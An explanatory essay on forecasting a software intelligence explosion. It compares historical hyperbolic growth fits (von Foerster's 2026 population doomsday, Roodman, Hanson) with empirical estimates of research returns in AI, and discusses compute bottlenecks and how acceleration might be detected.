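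At least three years' worth of progress, at the recent overall pace, occurs within one year in 57 per cent of runs, and at least ten years' worth in 18 per cent. For four months, the figures are 41 and 12 per cent. These are the chances of reaching a finite target within a set time, so they are meaningful whether r is above or below the threshold of 1. They are calculated over all runs, including the about 42 per cent with r below 1.

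The results also show that whether r is above 1 is only loosely related to how much progress happens in the first year. If r is 0.9 from the start, the initial speed-up is 32 and the other parameters are at their medians, the equations give three years' progress in about eight months, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is 1.2 but the initial speed-up is only 2, the first year brings barely more than one year's progress.

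When all four parameters are at their medians, progress never becomes more than about 16 per cent faster than it was just after automation. After about seven doublings, r drops below 1 and progress starts to slow. Such a run still fits a little over three years' progress into its first year because of the initial eightfold speed-up. Keeping that speed-up for the whole year would have given four years' progress. Much of the 57 per cent therefore depends on the size of the initial speed-up, and rather little on whether the loop is supercritical. The estimate of that speed-up is based partly on a survey of five researchers.

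For the most extreme outcomes, the distance to the limits of software matters more. Davidson and Houlden regard 30 years' progress in one year as out of reach without a major change in how AI works, a conclusion that follows almost directly from their range for this distance, which stops at 16 years. They got the range by comparing AI training with human learning and then guessing how far human learning could be improved. In a LessWrong comment under *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of them accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. This makes the 18 per cent more doubtful than the 57 per cent.

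A forecaster must also choose which parameters to draw independently. The paper draws r and p, and acknowledges the objection that λ and β are more fundamental. Its defence is that the best available evidence is about r, so a high draw of p should come with a higher β to keep r where the evidence puts it. That seems right, but the choice affects the forecast dates. With p at 0.3, an r of 2 gives an ε of 0.15, and no value of r can raise ε above 0.3. When Li and colleagues instead fix β at 1.01, an r of 2 gives an ε of 1.01 and, for the same g, a singularity almost seven times sooner.

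### Usable summaries

Quantiles are the simplest replacement for averages. A quantile depends only on the order of the outcomes, so "never" can rank last without affecting the rest. The table applies the worked example's distribution of r to all cases, including those below the threshold.

| Share of cases that get there by then | Thousandfold rise in A | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 months | 7.4 months |
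| 25% | 11.8 months | 12.1 months |
| 50% | 22 months | 27 months |
| 75% | 46 months | never |
| 90% | 91 months | never |

The two columns agree at the early end because a high ε makes every large target arrive at about the same time. They diverge towards the late end, where the singularity column is also unstable. Its 70 per cent point is 12.6 years, its 74 per cent point is about 165 years, and its 75 per cent point does not exist. The date of a thousandfold rise moves by only about seven months between the 70 and 75 per cent points. A forecaster's 75 per cent date for a singularity therefore depends mostly on whether the assumed chance of r > 1 is 74 or 76 per cent.

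A forecast can also give the probability of crossing a target by a given date, which is a useful form for planning. Under this distribution, the probability of a thousandfold rise within five years is 82 per cent, and the probability of a singularity in that time is 63 per cent. Researchers could also check the first forecast against what happens, if they can agree on how to measure A.

Splitting such a figure by regime lets a reader who rejects the 74 per cent substitute another chance of r > 1 without redoing the calculation. If r is above 1, a thousandfold rise within five years is certain in this model, because the rise takes 45 months even at ε = 0. If r is below 1, the chance of such a rise is about 30 per cent. For example, if the chance of r > 1 were 40 per cent and the chance of the rise when r is below 1 stayed at 30 per cent, the total would be 58 per cent.

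A fixed delay between discovery and use would remove every date in the singularity column, but it would only push back the dates for finite targets, such as a thousandfold rise.

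## The historical test: fitting hyperbolas to population and world output

Forecasters have fitted hyperbolas to human history for more than sixty years. In November 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* with a fitted curve for world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They gave the exponent to within 1 per cent. World population on that day was about 8.3 billion.

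### The forecast and its date

Von Foerster and his co-authors began from a contrast with fruit flies. Flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so crowding slows their growth. People can communicate and cooperate, and the authors supposed that a larger population would cope better with its environment and so grow faster. They made the growth rate depend on a power of the population, N, which gives the growth equation with N in place of A. They then fitted the solution to 24 published estimates of world population, the earliest from the time of Christ:

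N = 179 billion / (years remaining)^0.99

The power in this formula is 1/ε, so ε is 1.01 and the growth exponent is 2.01. The paper gives an error of 0.009 on the power and 5.5 years on the date. The formula's values typically differed from the historical estimates by about 7 per cent.

They also calculated that, with the same formula and the evidence of their day, Charlemagne could have dated the singularity to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they could date it to within about ten years, because they had to extrapolate only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. But that 4 per cent is calendar time, and the fitted curve doubles infinitely many times in the 69 years after 1958, compared with fewer than five times between the year 1 and 1958.

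On the day itself, *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) compared the formula's predictions with what had happened. The table combines Pielke's figures with figures for 1975 and 2000 from *El estudio científico de 1960 que revela la fecha exacta del fin* (2026), a Colombian news report by Blu Radio.

| Year | Formula | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1975 | 3.65 billion | 3.97 billion |
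| 1990 | 5.0 billion | over 5 billion (since 1987) |
| 2000 | 6.87 billion | 6.25 billion |
| 2026 | over 200 billion | 8.3 billion |

For thirty years the formula's estimates were, if anything, too low. Umpleby's 1987 follow-up in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says population fell below the formula in about 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still puts population above it in 1994. The curves were crossing at about that time, so the disagreement is small.

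The growth rate had begun to fall much earlier. The formula predicted growth of 1.5 per cent a year in 1960, 2.7 per cent in 1990 and 14 per cent in 2020. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that the actual rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968 and had halved by 2020. (IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) puts the peak at about 2.3 per cent in 1963.) Population grew faster than the formula predicted in the 1960s, so it got ahead of the forecast and stayed ahead until the 1990s. Someone who checked only the level of population would have kept trusting the forecast for about 25 years after growth had begun to slow. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, said that von Foerster's picture was correct just when it stopped being correct.

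Demographers objected from the start. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls one of their arguments, that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes to make a baby. This minimum generation time does rule out a literal singularity. But the forecast had failed three decades before that limit could matter, because the formula's doubling time falls below nine months only in the spring of 2025, when the predicted population is 120 billion.

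The forecast was conditional. The paper's subtitle says that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as it had for two millennia, and Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe it would. He and his co-authors wanted governments to hold population constant, which they thought would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. The birth rate is now slightly less than half that level, mostly because families chose to have fewer children.

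### Kremer's mechanism and how it broke

The 1960 paper gave only a loose reason why growth should rise with population. Michael Kremer supplied a proper one in 1993. First, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone else can copy it, so the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Second, land is limited, so when technology lifts incomes above subsistence, more children survive and population rises until incomes fall back to that level.

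Population therefore follows technology. If a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports m per cent more people, population grows m times as fast as technology, so its growth rate, like technology's, is proportional to the number of people. This makes ε exactly 1, close to the value von Foerster and his co-authors got by fitting a curve.

To avoid depending on one long curve, Kremer compared regions that had lost contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most room for people should have advanced furthest by the time European ships reconnected them. As predicted, the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas with their cities and farms, then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers,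 and then Tasmania, whose people had a much simpler set of tools. On Flinders Island, the population had died out.

Luck is a poor explanation for this, since two unrelated rankings of five regions have only a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. But a larger landmass also has more species to domesticate and a wider range of climates, and five cases are too few to separate these advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The test is much better evidence for the direction of Kremer's effect than for a particular exponent.

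Jones's equation shows what the mechanism depends on. If the number of researchers is proportional to population, and population is proportional to A^m, where A is technology, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λm−β)

and ε for technology is λm − β. (Kremer's simplest case has λ = 1 and β = 0. Then ε is m for technology, which corresponds to 1 for population.)

In the last two centuries, m changed. As countries grew richer, more urban and better schooled, their death rates fell and then their birth rates fell too, which demographers call the demographic transition. Better technology now raises income per person instead of population. Once further improvements no longer increase the population, m is zero and ε is −β, which is negative if ideas get harder to find. The exponent thus went from clearly above the critical value to below it. Refining the 1960 estimate could not have revealed this change, because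 ε had been about 1 for most of the period the data covered.

### Roodman's random shocks

Population growth slowed, but output per person kept rising, so total output might still follow a hyperbola. David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, tested this with estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars.

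Roodman also wanted to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions. If Y is gross world product, his equation has the form

dY = (cY^(1+ε) + bY)dt + vY^(1+ε/2)dW

The first term is the familiar power law. The second lets output grow at a constant percentage rate, or decay at one, for instance as buildings wear out. In the third, dW is a random shock drawn afresh at every instant, and v sets the size of the shocks. The shocks push Y^(−ε) off the straight line it follows in the smooth equation, so the singularity can come early, late, or in principle never.

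The shocks greatly change when the economy explodes in an individual history, but they hardly affect whether it does. Roodman simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. Starting from actual output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median explosion date of 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range for that median of 16 years either side, and a 1 in 10^69 chance that the economy never explodes. Roodman's output figures for ten years and one year before 2047 imply an ε of about 0.56. The abstract of his technical paper, Roodman (2026), still gives 2047 as the median.

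The actual series stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories, which Roodman regards as a good fit. This is a weak test, because he fitted the model to the same data. In a harder test, he fitted the model only to the data before each of 14 dates, simulated forward, and noted the percentile of the real figure among the simulated ones. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

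The model's errors came in runs. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile each time, and all four results since 1990 were low. Under the smooth power law with a singularity in 2047, output would have grown by a factor of 2.5 between 2000 and 2019, but it doubled. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth had broken with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than his model allows. The runs also cast doubt on the 16-year range, because the model treats shocks in different periods as independent. If shocks persist for a century, twelve thousand years of history contain far fewer independent observations than the calculation assumes.

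### A hyperbola or a series of steps

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson instead fitted the same history with a sequence of exponential phases, which roughly correspond to foraging, farming and industry. World output doubled about every 230,000 years in the first phase and about every 900 years in the second, with a fairly quick transition between them. Each phase has ε = 0, so growth accelerates through a few jumps in g rather than along one continuous curve.

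The two descriptions lead to very different forecasts. If growth is hyperbolic, acceleration is normal and 2047 is a natural guess. With phases, the growth rate may stay flat for a long time and then jump with little warning. In 2022 the forecaster Ege Erdil used Hanson's estimates to ask when the next jump might come. Foraging had lasted 8.9 doublings and farming 7.5, and industry had already lasted about ten. His median was roughly seven more doublings, or about 140 years at the current pace of about 20 years each. Two data points can't support a precise estimate, and when Erdil switched to a distribution with a heavier tail, the late dates in his forecast became much later.

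Erdil's main objection to the hyperbola was that income per person in the richest countries, such as Britain and the United States, has grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries, whereas on a hyperbola the growth rate would rise. This could be a coincidence produced by random shocks, but one lasting so long should still lower confidence in the model. He also pointed out that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain and the Netherlands rather than in China or India, which had many more people.

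Critics replied that British growth had not been so constant. Income per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, or about 0.8 per cent a year in the first century and 1.6 per cent in the second. One critic thought a hyperbola would have implied a fourfold acceleration, so the observed twofold acceleration falls between the two views. Total British output had also grown by 0.6 per cent a year between 1476 and 1781, well before factories and far faster than in other farming societies. Erdil accepted this as evidence for a smoother process and said the picture was less clear than he had thought. The point about China is also weaker than it looks, because Kremer's model treats regions that exchange ideas as one population and so does not predict where in the Old World an acceleration will start.

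Another reply is to accept that growth has been steady and explain why. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* points to models like Jones's, in which steady growth needs an exponentially growing population. Population grew roughly exponentially after 1880, so such models predict roughly steady growth. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, adds the demographic transition to reconcile 150 years of constant growth in the leading economies with ten thousand years of acceleration worldwide.

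This seems the best account of the three. It explains the last 150 years without needing a coincidence, and it attributes the change to the fall in births, which is independently observed. Hanson's phases also match the recent record poorly. His fit has the industrial phase heading for growth of about 12 per cent a year, and the world economy has never come near that. The fit also has eight adjustable parameters, so one would expect it to follow the past closely.

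### How good are the ancient figures?

Much of this argument rests on estimates rather than recorded numbers. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE multiplies an estimated population of 4 million by 400 dollars per person, a conventional value for bare subsistence, and his next figure is for 5,000 years later. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population history many of these studies use, wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." The length of Hanson's foraging phase varies by a factor of ten depending on whether it starts two million or 200,000 years ago.

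These errors have a fairly small effect on the exponent. A power law through only the first and last points of Roodman's series, with the singularity fixed at 2047, has an ε of 0.56. Doubling the output of 10,000 BCE raises ε to 0.60, and halving it lowers ε to 0.53. Output grew about 46,000-fold between the two points, so no plausible correction to the starting figure would bring ε down to zero.

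Bad data are a much bigger problem for the dispute between hyperbolas and phases, which is about what happened between the end points. Judging whether farming brought a sudden jump or a gradual rise requires population estimates for a few millennia without censuses. If a historian filled such a gap by assuming smooth growth, a smooth curve will fit well for that reason alone. One of Erdil's critics thought the record contained at most one clear case of a sudden jump, and that even this case rested on guesses about early populations.

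### What the error ranges left out

The 5.5-year error given for the date in 1960 assumed that the equation was right and only its constants were uncertain. Even under that assumption, it may have been too small. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics blog, finds by eye that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if the power in the formula is 1.17 instead of 0.99, which makes ε about 0.85. The stated error also left out a larger uncertainty, which was whether the mechanism would change.

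A rough calculation shows how much this omission could matter. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 had known ε exactly but had allowed a 10 per cent chance each decade that better technology would stop producing more people. The mechanism would then have had about a 50 per cent chance of surviving the 66 years to 2026, and better population data could not have raised it. The demographer Peter McDonald, quoted by IBTimes UK, says fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, so a forecaster had reason to allow for some such risk.

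Roodman acknowledges in a note that his interval has the same gap. The interval covers random shocks and errors in the fitted parameters, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. The 1 in 10^69 chance of no explosion therefore holds only if that structure is right. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong in a way that prevents an explosion, the real probability of no explosion is about 1 per cent.

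If AI systems can do research, higher output can again pay for more researchers, through more chips rather than more children. Several of Erdil's critics expected growth to then return to its old accelerating path. Erdil doubted this. He thought AI was the most likely cause of the next jump in growth, but expected another exponential phase to follow. The historical record gives some support to the idea that a closed loop between output and researchers speeds up growth, but very little reason to expect the old exponent. The value of m in that exponent depended on how many more people a better plough could feed. In the new loop, it would depend on how many more automated researchers could be run with a better algorithm.

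## What studies of research productivity say about the exponent

In models of AI research, the returns ratio, r, determines which side of the threshold the system is on. Economists and AI researchers have estimated r from records of human research, mostly in software. Their central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, and most of the ranges around them include 1.

### Dividing output by effort

In Jones's research production function, technology grows at a rate g_A, which equals δE^λ A^(−β), where E is research effort. Growing effort pushes this rate up, and the rising difficulty of finding ideas pushes it down. If effort grows at a rate g_E, then

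d(log g_A)/dt = λg_E − βg_A

When technology improves at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, so

r = λ/β = g_A/g_E

In other words, r is the number of times output doubles while effort doubles once.

Suppose research effort grows fourfold a year (a made-up figure), which is two doublings. If software efficiency grows threefold a year, it doubles 1.58 times, and r is 0.79. If it grows sixfold, it doubles 2.58 times, and r is 1.29. Threefold is close to several published estimates, and one of them has a 90 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold, which includes sixfold. Uncertainty about this measurement alone could therefore put AI research on either side of the threshold.

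The division gives only the ratio of λ to β, so ε, which equals λ(1 − 1/r), stays unknown until someone measures λ.

The division also misleads when growth has not been steady. Suppose the true r is 1.3, λ is ½, and effort in some field has long grown by 49 per cent a year. Effort then starts to grow 2.3-fold a year. Progress speeds up only gradually, so two years later the division gives an r of 0.88. If λ were 1, progress would adjust faster and the division would give 1.08. AI laboratories began hiring much faster in late 2022, so estimates of r that use their recent staff numbers may well be too low.

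Output also has to be measured in the right units, because the condition r > 1 assumes that doubling A doubles the supply of research labour. This holds if A is the efficiency of running AI systems, but most studies use the efficiency of training them. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, note that training efficiency can substitute for running efficiency only if the effective number of AI researchers rises in proportion to the computing power used to train them.

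### Estimates from chips to language models

In the best-known study of this kind, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) found that keeping up the regular doubling of components on a chip took 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. GovAI cites their work as evidence of diminishing returns in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

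But ideas can get harder to find while r stays well above 1. Over those four decades, the number of components doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was about 5. A similar calculation for the whole US economy gives an r of about a third. Neither figure applies directly to AI, because doubling the components on a chip, or the productivity of an economy, does not double the supply of researchers.

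Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software in 2024. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Epoch AI's summary of their paper, explains that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. Computer chess is an exception because chess programs have ratings going back many years. They estimated r at 0.83 for chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and at about 1.4 for computer vision, where they had much less data.

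Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) compared how quickly software had improved in several fields with how quickly research inputs had grown, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Ho and Whitfill then estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research effort by the number of papers published in each field. Tadepalli instead divided several measures of AI efficiency by the growth in laboratory staff.

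| Study | Field | Central r | Range | Chance that r > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 13% |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 | none given |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 58% |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 74% |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 97% |
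| Tadepalli | mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |

The ranges for chess and Tadepalli are 95 per cent intervals, and Ho and Whitfill's are 90 per cent. The chances for chess and for Ho and Whitfill's estimates come from fitting a bell curve to the published range (for Ho and Whitfill, to the logarithm of r).

Averaging these rows as if they were separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake. Computer vision appears twice in the table and again in the 2024 paper, which Ho co-wrote. Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate, but it is the field least like large language model development.

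### Where 1.40 and 1.01 come from

The 17-month calculation and the dates based on it used λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Li and colleagues attribute both values to the supplementary materials of Chan and colleagues' working paper, which takes its estimates of r from Ho and Whitfill.

The 90 per cent range in Li and colleagues' worked example, 0.727 to 2.094, matches Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision after rounding. The example's 74 per cent chance that r > 1 therefore applies to computer vision. With Ho and Whitfill's range for language models, the chance would have been 97 per cent.

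The values of λ and β probably come from the same computer-vision analysis. Their ratio is 1.386, somewhat above the central estimate of 1.26. This does not contradict the estimate, because the median of a ratio can differ from the ratio of two medians.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries arrive 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated one another's work and also made one another much more productive. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic. They had only an average rate of software progress for each field, not a year-by-year record, and could not estimate the two exponents separately with much precision. They hope the ratio of the two is more reliable.

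Even if the ratio is right, ε may not be 0.39. With r at 1.386, ε is 0.28 if λ is 1 and 0.07 if λ is ¼. Nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between these values.

### Who counts as a researcher

Counting papers has some advantages over counting people, since a productive researcher publishes more. But a count of one field's papers leaves out work the field borrows from elsewhere. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, uses "residual connections" that owe much to computer vision research, which a count of language-processing papers would miss. Such a count also misses people who train models but never publish.

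Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. This method has the opposite gap, because it leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise the estimate of r. The correction would be small if ideas from outside the big laboratories seldom work at the scale of the largest models.

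The estimate of r depends heavily on which workforce is counted. Staff at the leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, while Tadepalli puts the growth of research and engineering staff across the whole sector at 23 per cent a year. If software efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, r is a little above 1 with the first figure and about 4.4 with the second. The true value of r is presumably somewhere between, because laboratories use outside work but rely more on their own.

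### How fast software improves

The yearly gain in efficiency at a fixed level of performance is also uncertain. Tadepalli collects four measurements of it. The table divides each by the growth of laboratory staff and, separately, by a measure of effort that also includes computing power.

| What became cheaper | Gain per year | r, staff only | r, staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a language model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.36 | 1.02 |
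| Training a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7-fold | 1.15 | 0.86 |
| Training an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5-fold | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Training a language model, counting only gains available at any scale | 1.09-fold | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The first row measures the quantity used in the theory, the number of AI researchers that a given stock of chips can run. But the estimate is based on the prices of a small set of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The training measurements cover about ten years but mostly predate the hiring boom, so dividing them by recent staff growth mixes two periods.

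Prices can also be a misleading measure of algorithmic progress. The price of reaching a fixed score has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, which would put r between 2.6 and 7.9. But much of that fall came from cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and spending more on training to make models cheaper to run. The first row uses only the part that its source attributes to better algorithms.

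The last row comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older language models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more in larger training runs contributed a factor of about 2,700, and only a 2.6-fold gain was available at every scale.

Efficiency can appear to rise without any new discoveries if existing designs save more computing power in larger training runs. Suppose that a new design cuts the computing power needed for a small run by half and for a large one by 90%. If a laboratory moves from small runs to large ones, its measured efficiency gain rises from twofold to tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such designs might account for much of the measured gain. In a software explosion with a fixed stock of chips, training runs would stop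 growing and this source of progress would disappear.

An r of 0.1 is still too low. Researchers had to find the designs that work well at large scale, and a laboratory that already has a large stock of chips could look for more of them. Nobody knows the exact r for a fixed stock of chips, but it lies between 0.1 and the values in the other rows.

Tadepalli averages the four measurements, giving half the weight to the first, and gets an r of 1.07. Leaving out the last measurement would raise r to 1.26. For efficiency growth, Tadepalli then uses a range of about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, which excludes the 1.09-fold in the last row, even though that is one of the four figures it is based on. Both conditions for an explosion hold in 49 per cent of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability.

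Better data may also explain some of the gain. Cleaner training text can let a model reach the same score with less computing power, and most studies count this as software progress. If laboratories depended mainly on finding more human writing, more researchers would not help much. GovAI reports that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. But AI systems can filter data, write practice problems and check their own answers, so better data could still be part of the loop. These methods work best in fields such as mathematics and coding, where checking is quick.

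### Chips and staff grew together

OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year over the same period in which its staff grew 2.3-fold. Because both rose quickly and fairly steadily, we can't tell from the record how much progress each produced. Ho and Whitfill weight computing and staff by their shares of research spending, which is correct if markets are competitive. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing, so computing's share was 59 per cent. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises that share to about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill use two-thirds.

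With these weights, research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew an estimated threefold a year, which gives an r of 0.96. Counting only staff would have given an r of 1.29.

Computing power can also raise the threshold for r. If it contributes two-thirds of research effort and stays fixed while AI labour grows, r has to exceed 3 for growth to accelerate (the case of σ = 1 in the earlier discussion of bottlenecks). All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are well below 3. For the OpenAI figures to give an r that high, software efficiency would have to grow more than thirtyfold a year.

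That conclusion depends on how well labour can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Counting all research computing power, they found a σ of 2.58, which makes labour a good substitute for computing power. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they assumed that useful experiments must be about as large as the biggest training runs. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions.

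With the first value, a singularity requires r > 1. With the second, no r is high enough unless better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu's data do not show which assumption about experiments is right. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives some support to the pessimistic one, reporting that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test. But GovAI notes that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and they might get better at this.

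### From human to automated research

Every published estimate of r comes from research done mainly by people. If OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year for three years, its record covers a roughly thirteenfold increase in labour. GovAI estimates that a leading laboratory's computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, while such companies now employ thousands of people. Applying the historical r to that workforce means extrapolating from a thirteenfold increase in labour to perhaps a thousandfold increase.

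Returns might fall sharply somewhere in that range. In Jones's equation, adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many copies of Alec Radford couldn't produce infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments and some ideas build on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation in which the existing level of software limits how much adding researchers can speed up progress. His equation seems more realistic, but it has another parameter to estimate, and the existing data are barely enough to estimate two.

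Automated researchers might be better than the people they replace, as well as more numerous. An AI system with better judgement might choose experiments that no number of ordinary researchers would have thought of. Ho and Whitfill think the returns to greater intelligence could be very high, which would raise r. They also point out that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, in which case measuring progress by intelligence would lower r. There is hardly any evidence on how much research a given increase in intelligence would add.

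### How strong is the case on either side?

The best evidence for an r above 1 is the estimate for language models, whose 90 per cent interval is entirely above 1. Two likely errors would make that estimate too low. The number of papers may overstate the growth of all the research behind language models, and assuming steady progress leaves out any acceleration since laboratories began training models to reason at length. The cost of running models has also fallen faster than staff numbers have grown.

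The evidence for an r below 1 comes from chess, which has the best data, and from OpenAI, where including computing power lowers the estimate to 0.96. The case is much stronger if scale accounts for most of the measured gains in efficiency. Even an r well above 1 may not be enough for an explosion if the number of chips is fixed, because r may then need to be 3 or more.

If effort means research labour alone, the evidence mildly favours an r above 1. But the bottleneck in computing power seems a better reason for doubt than any of the low estimates of r. A forecaster who dismisses the bottleneck needs a reason to expect that automated researchers could learn enough from small experiments, or that better software will reduce the computing power large ones need.

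### Measurements that would narrow the range

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, and knowing the growth of research effort would remove 11 per cent. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produces an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth do.

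The measurement would have to be very precise, though. With staff growing 2.36-fold a year, r is 1 if efficiency also grows 2.36-fold, and 1.07 if it grows 2.5-fold. Current methods cannot distinguish these two rates, but better data could rule out extreme values of r. For example, laboratories could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' retraining experiments on recent innovations, at several scales, and publish the cost of running their own models at a fixed level of performance.

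Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that most existing data come from tests of what AI systems can do, which may not reflect how far laboratories have automated their work. GovAI recommends that companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. These reports would allow better estimates of the weights that Ho and Whitfill had to guess from a single year's budget. Regulators could require them without asking companies to disclose any algorithms.

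Ho and Whitfill prefer experiments. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they suggest giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would remove the correlation between chips and staff that makes the historical data unreliable. A laboratory could also test how often algorithms found in small training runs still help in large ones. But checking a result at the largest scale takes enough computing power to train a leading model, and very few organisations have that much.

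Researchers need a sudden change in effort to separate λ from β. If a laboratory doubled its research staff, or moved half of them to other work, and kept its computing power the same, the immediate change in the rate of progress would indicate λ. Doubling the staff would speed up discovery by about 41 per cent if λ were near ½, and by 164 per cent if it were 1.40, the value used in the 17-month calculation, so even a rough measurement could distinguish the two.

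## Whether progress curves can reveal the regime

Estimates of r are too rough to show which side of the threshold AI research is on. Another approach is to check whether AI progress is speeding up, as a supercritical process would. But a process just above the threshold speeds up very slowly, and progress can also speed up for reasons other than feedback.

### An observer with perfect records

Li and colleagues calculate how long an observer would have to watch in a very easy case. As in their staircase model, improvements arrive one at a time after random waits, and the observer knows exactly when each one arrives. Either improvements keep arriving at the same average rate, which makes growth exponential, or each one raises the arrival rate by a fixed percentage. The observer knows the starting rate and what that percentage would be. After a set number of improvements, n, the observer must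 decide which process is occurring, with at most a 5 per cent chance of being wrong whichever it is.

The answer depends on ℓ, the amount that each improvement adds to the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. If each improvement multiplies A by 1+h, then ℓ = ε ln(1+h). When ℓ is small, the observer needs about

n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

improvements. The power of −2/3 comes from adding up the evidence. After k improvements, the logarithms of the two possible arrival rates differ by kℓ, and the next waiting time provides evidence roughly in proportion to the square of that difference. The sum of these squares over n improvements is about ℓ²n³/3. To keep this sum at the level a reliable decision requires, n has to rise fourfold when ℓ falls to an eighth.

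The table gives the exact results for ε = 0.39, with g again at 0.154 a month.

| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements needed | Growth in A by then | Average time to the decision | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 3.6-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 17-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 512-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
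| 900% | 5 | 100,000-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

If progress consists of many 1 per cent gains, the observer can recognise the acceleration with about 60 per cent of the expected time left. If it consists of doublings, the observer recognises the acceleration when progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start. In 90 per cent of these cases, between 0.85 and 2.8 months are left.

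The wait gets much longer closer to the threshold. With doublings and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives about 30 improvements, which raise A a billionfold. At the growth rate used here, they take about seven years on average if the process is accelerating and eleven if it is not. With 1 per cent gains and the same ε, the observer needs about 510 improvements, but these raise A only 160-fold and take about two and a half years. A detailed record of small gains is therefore far more useful than a list of breakthroughs.

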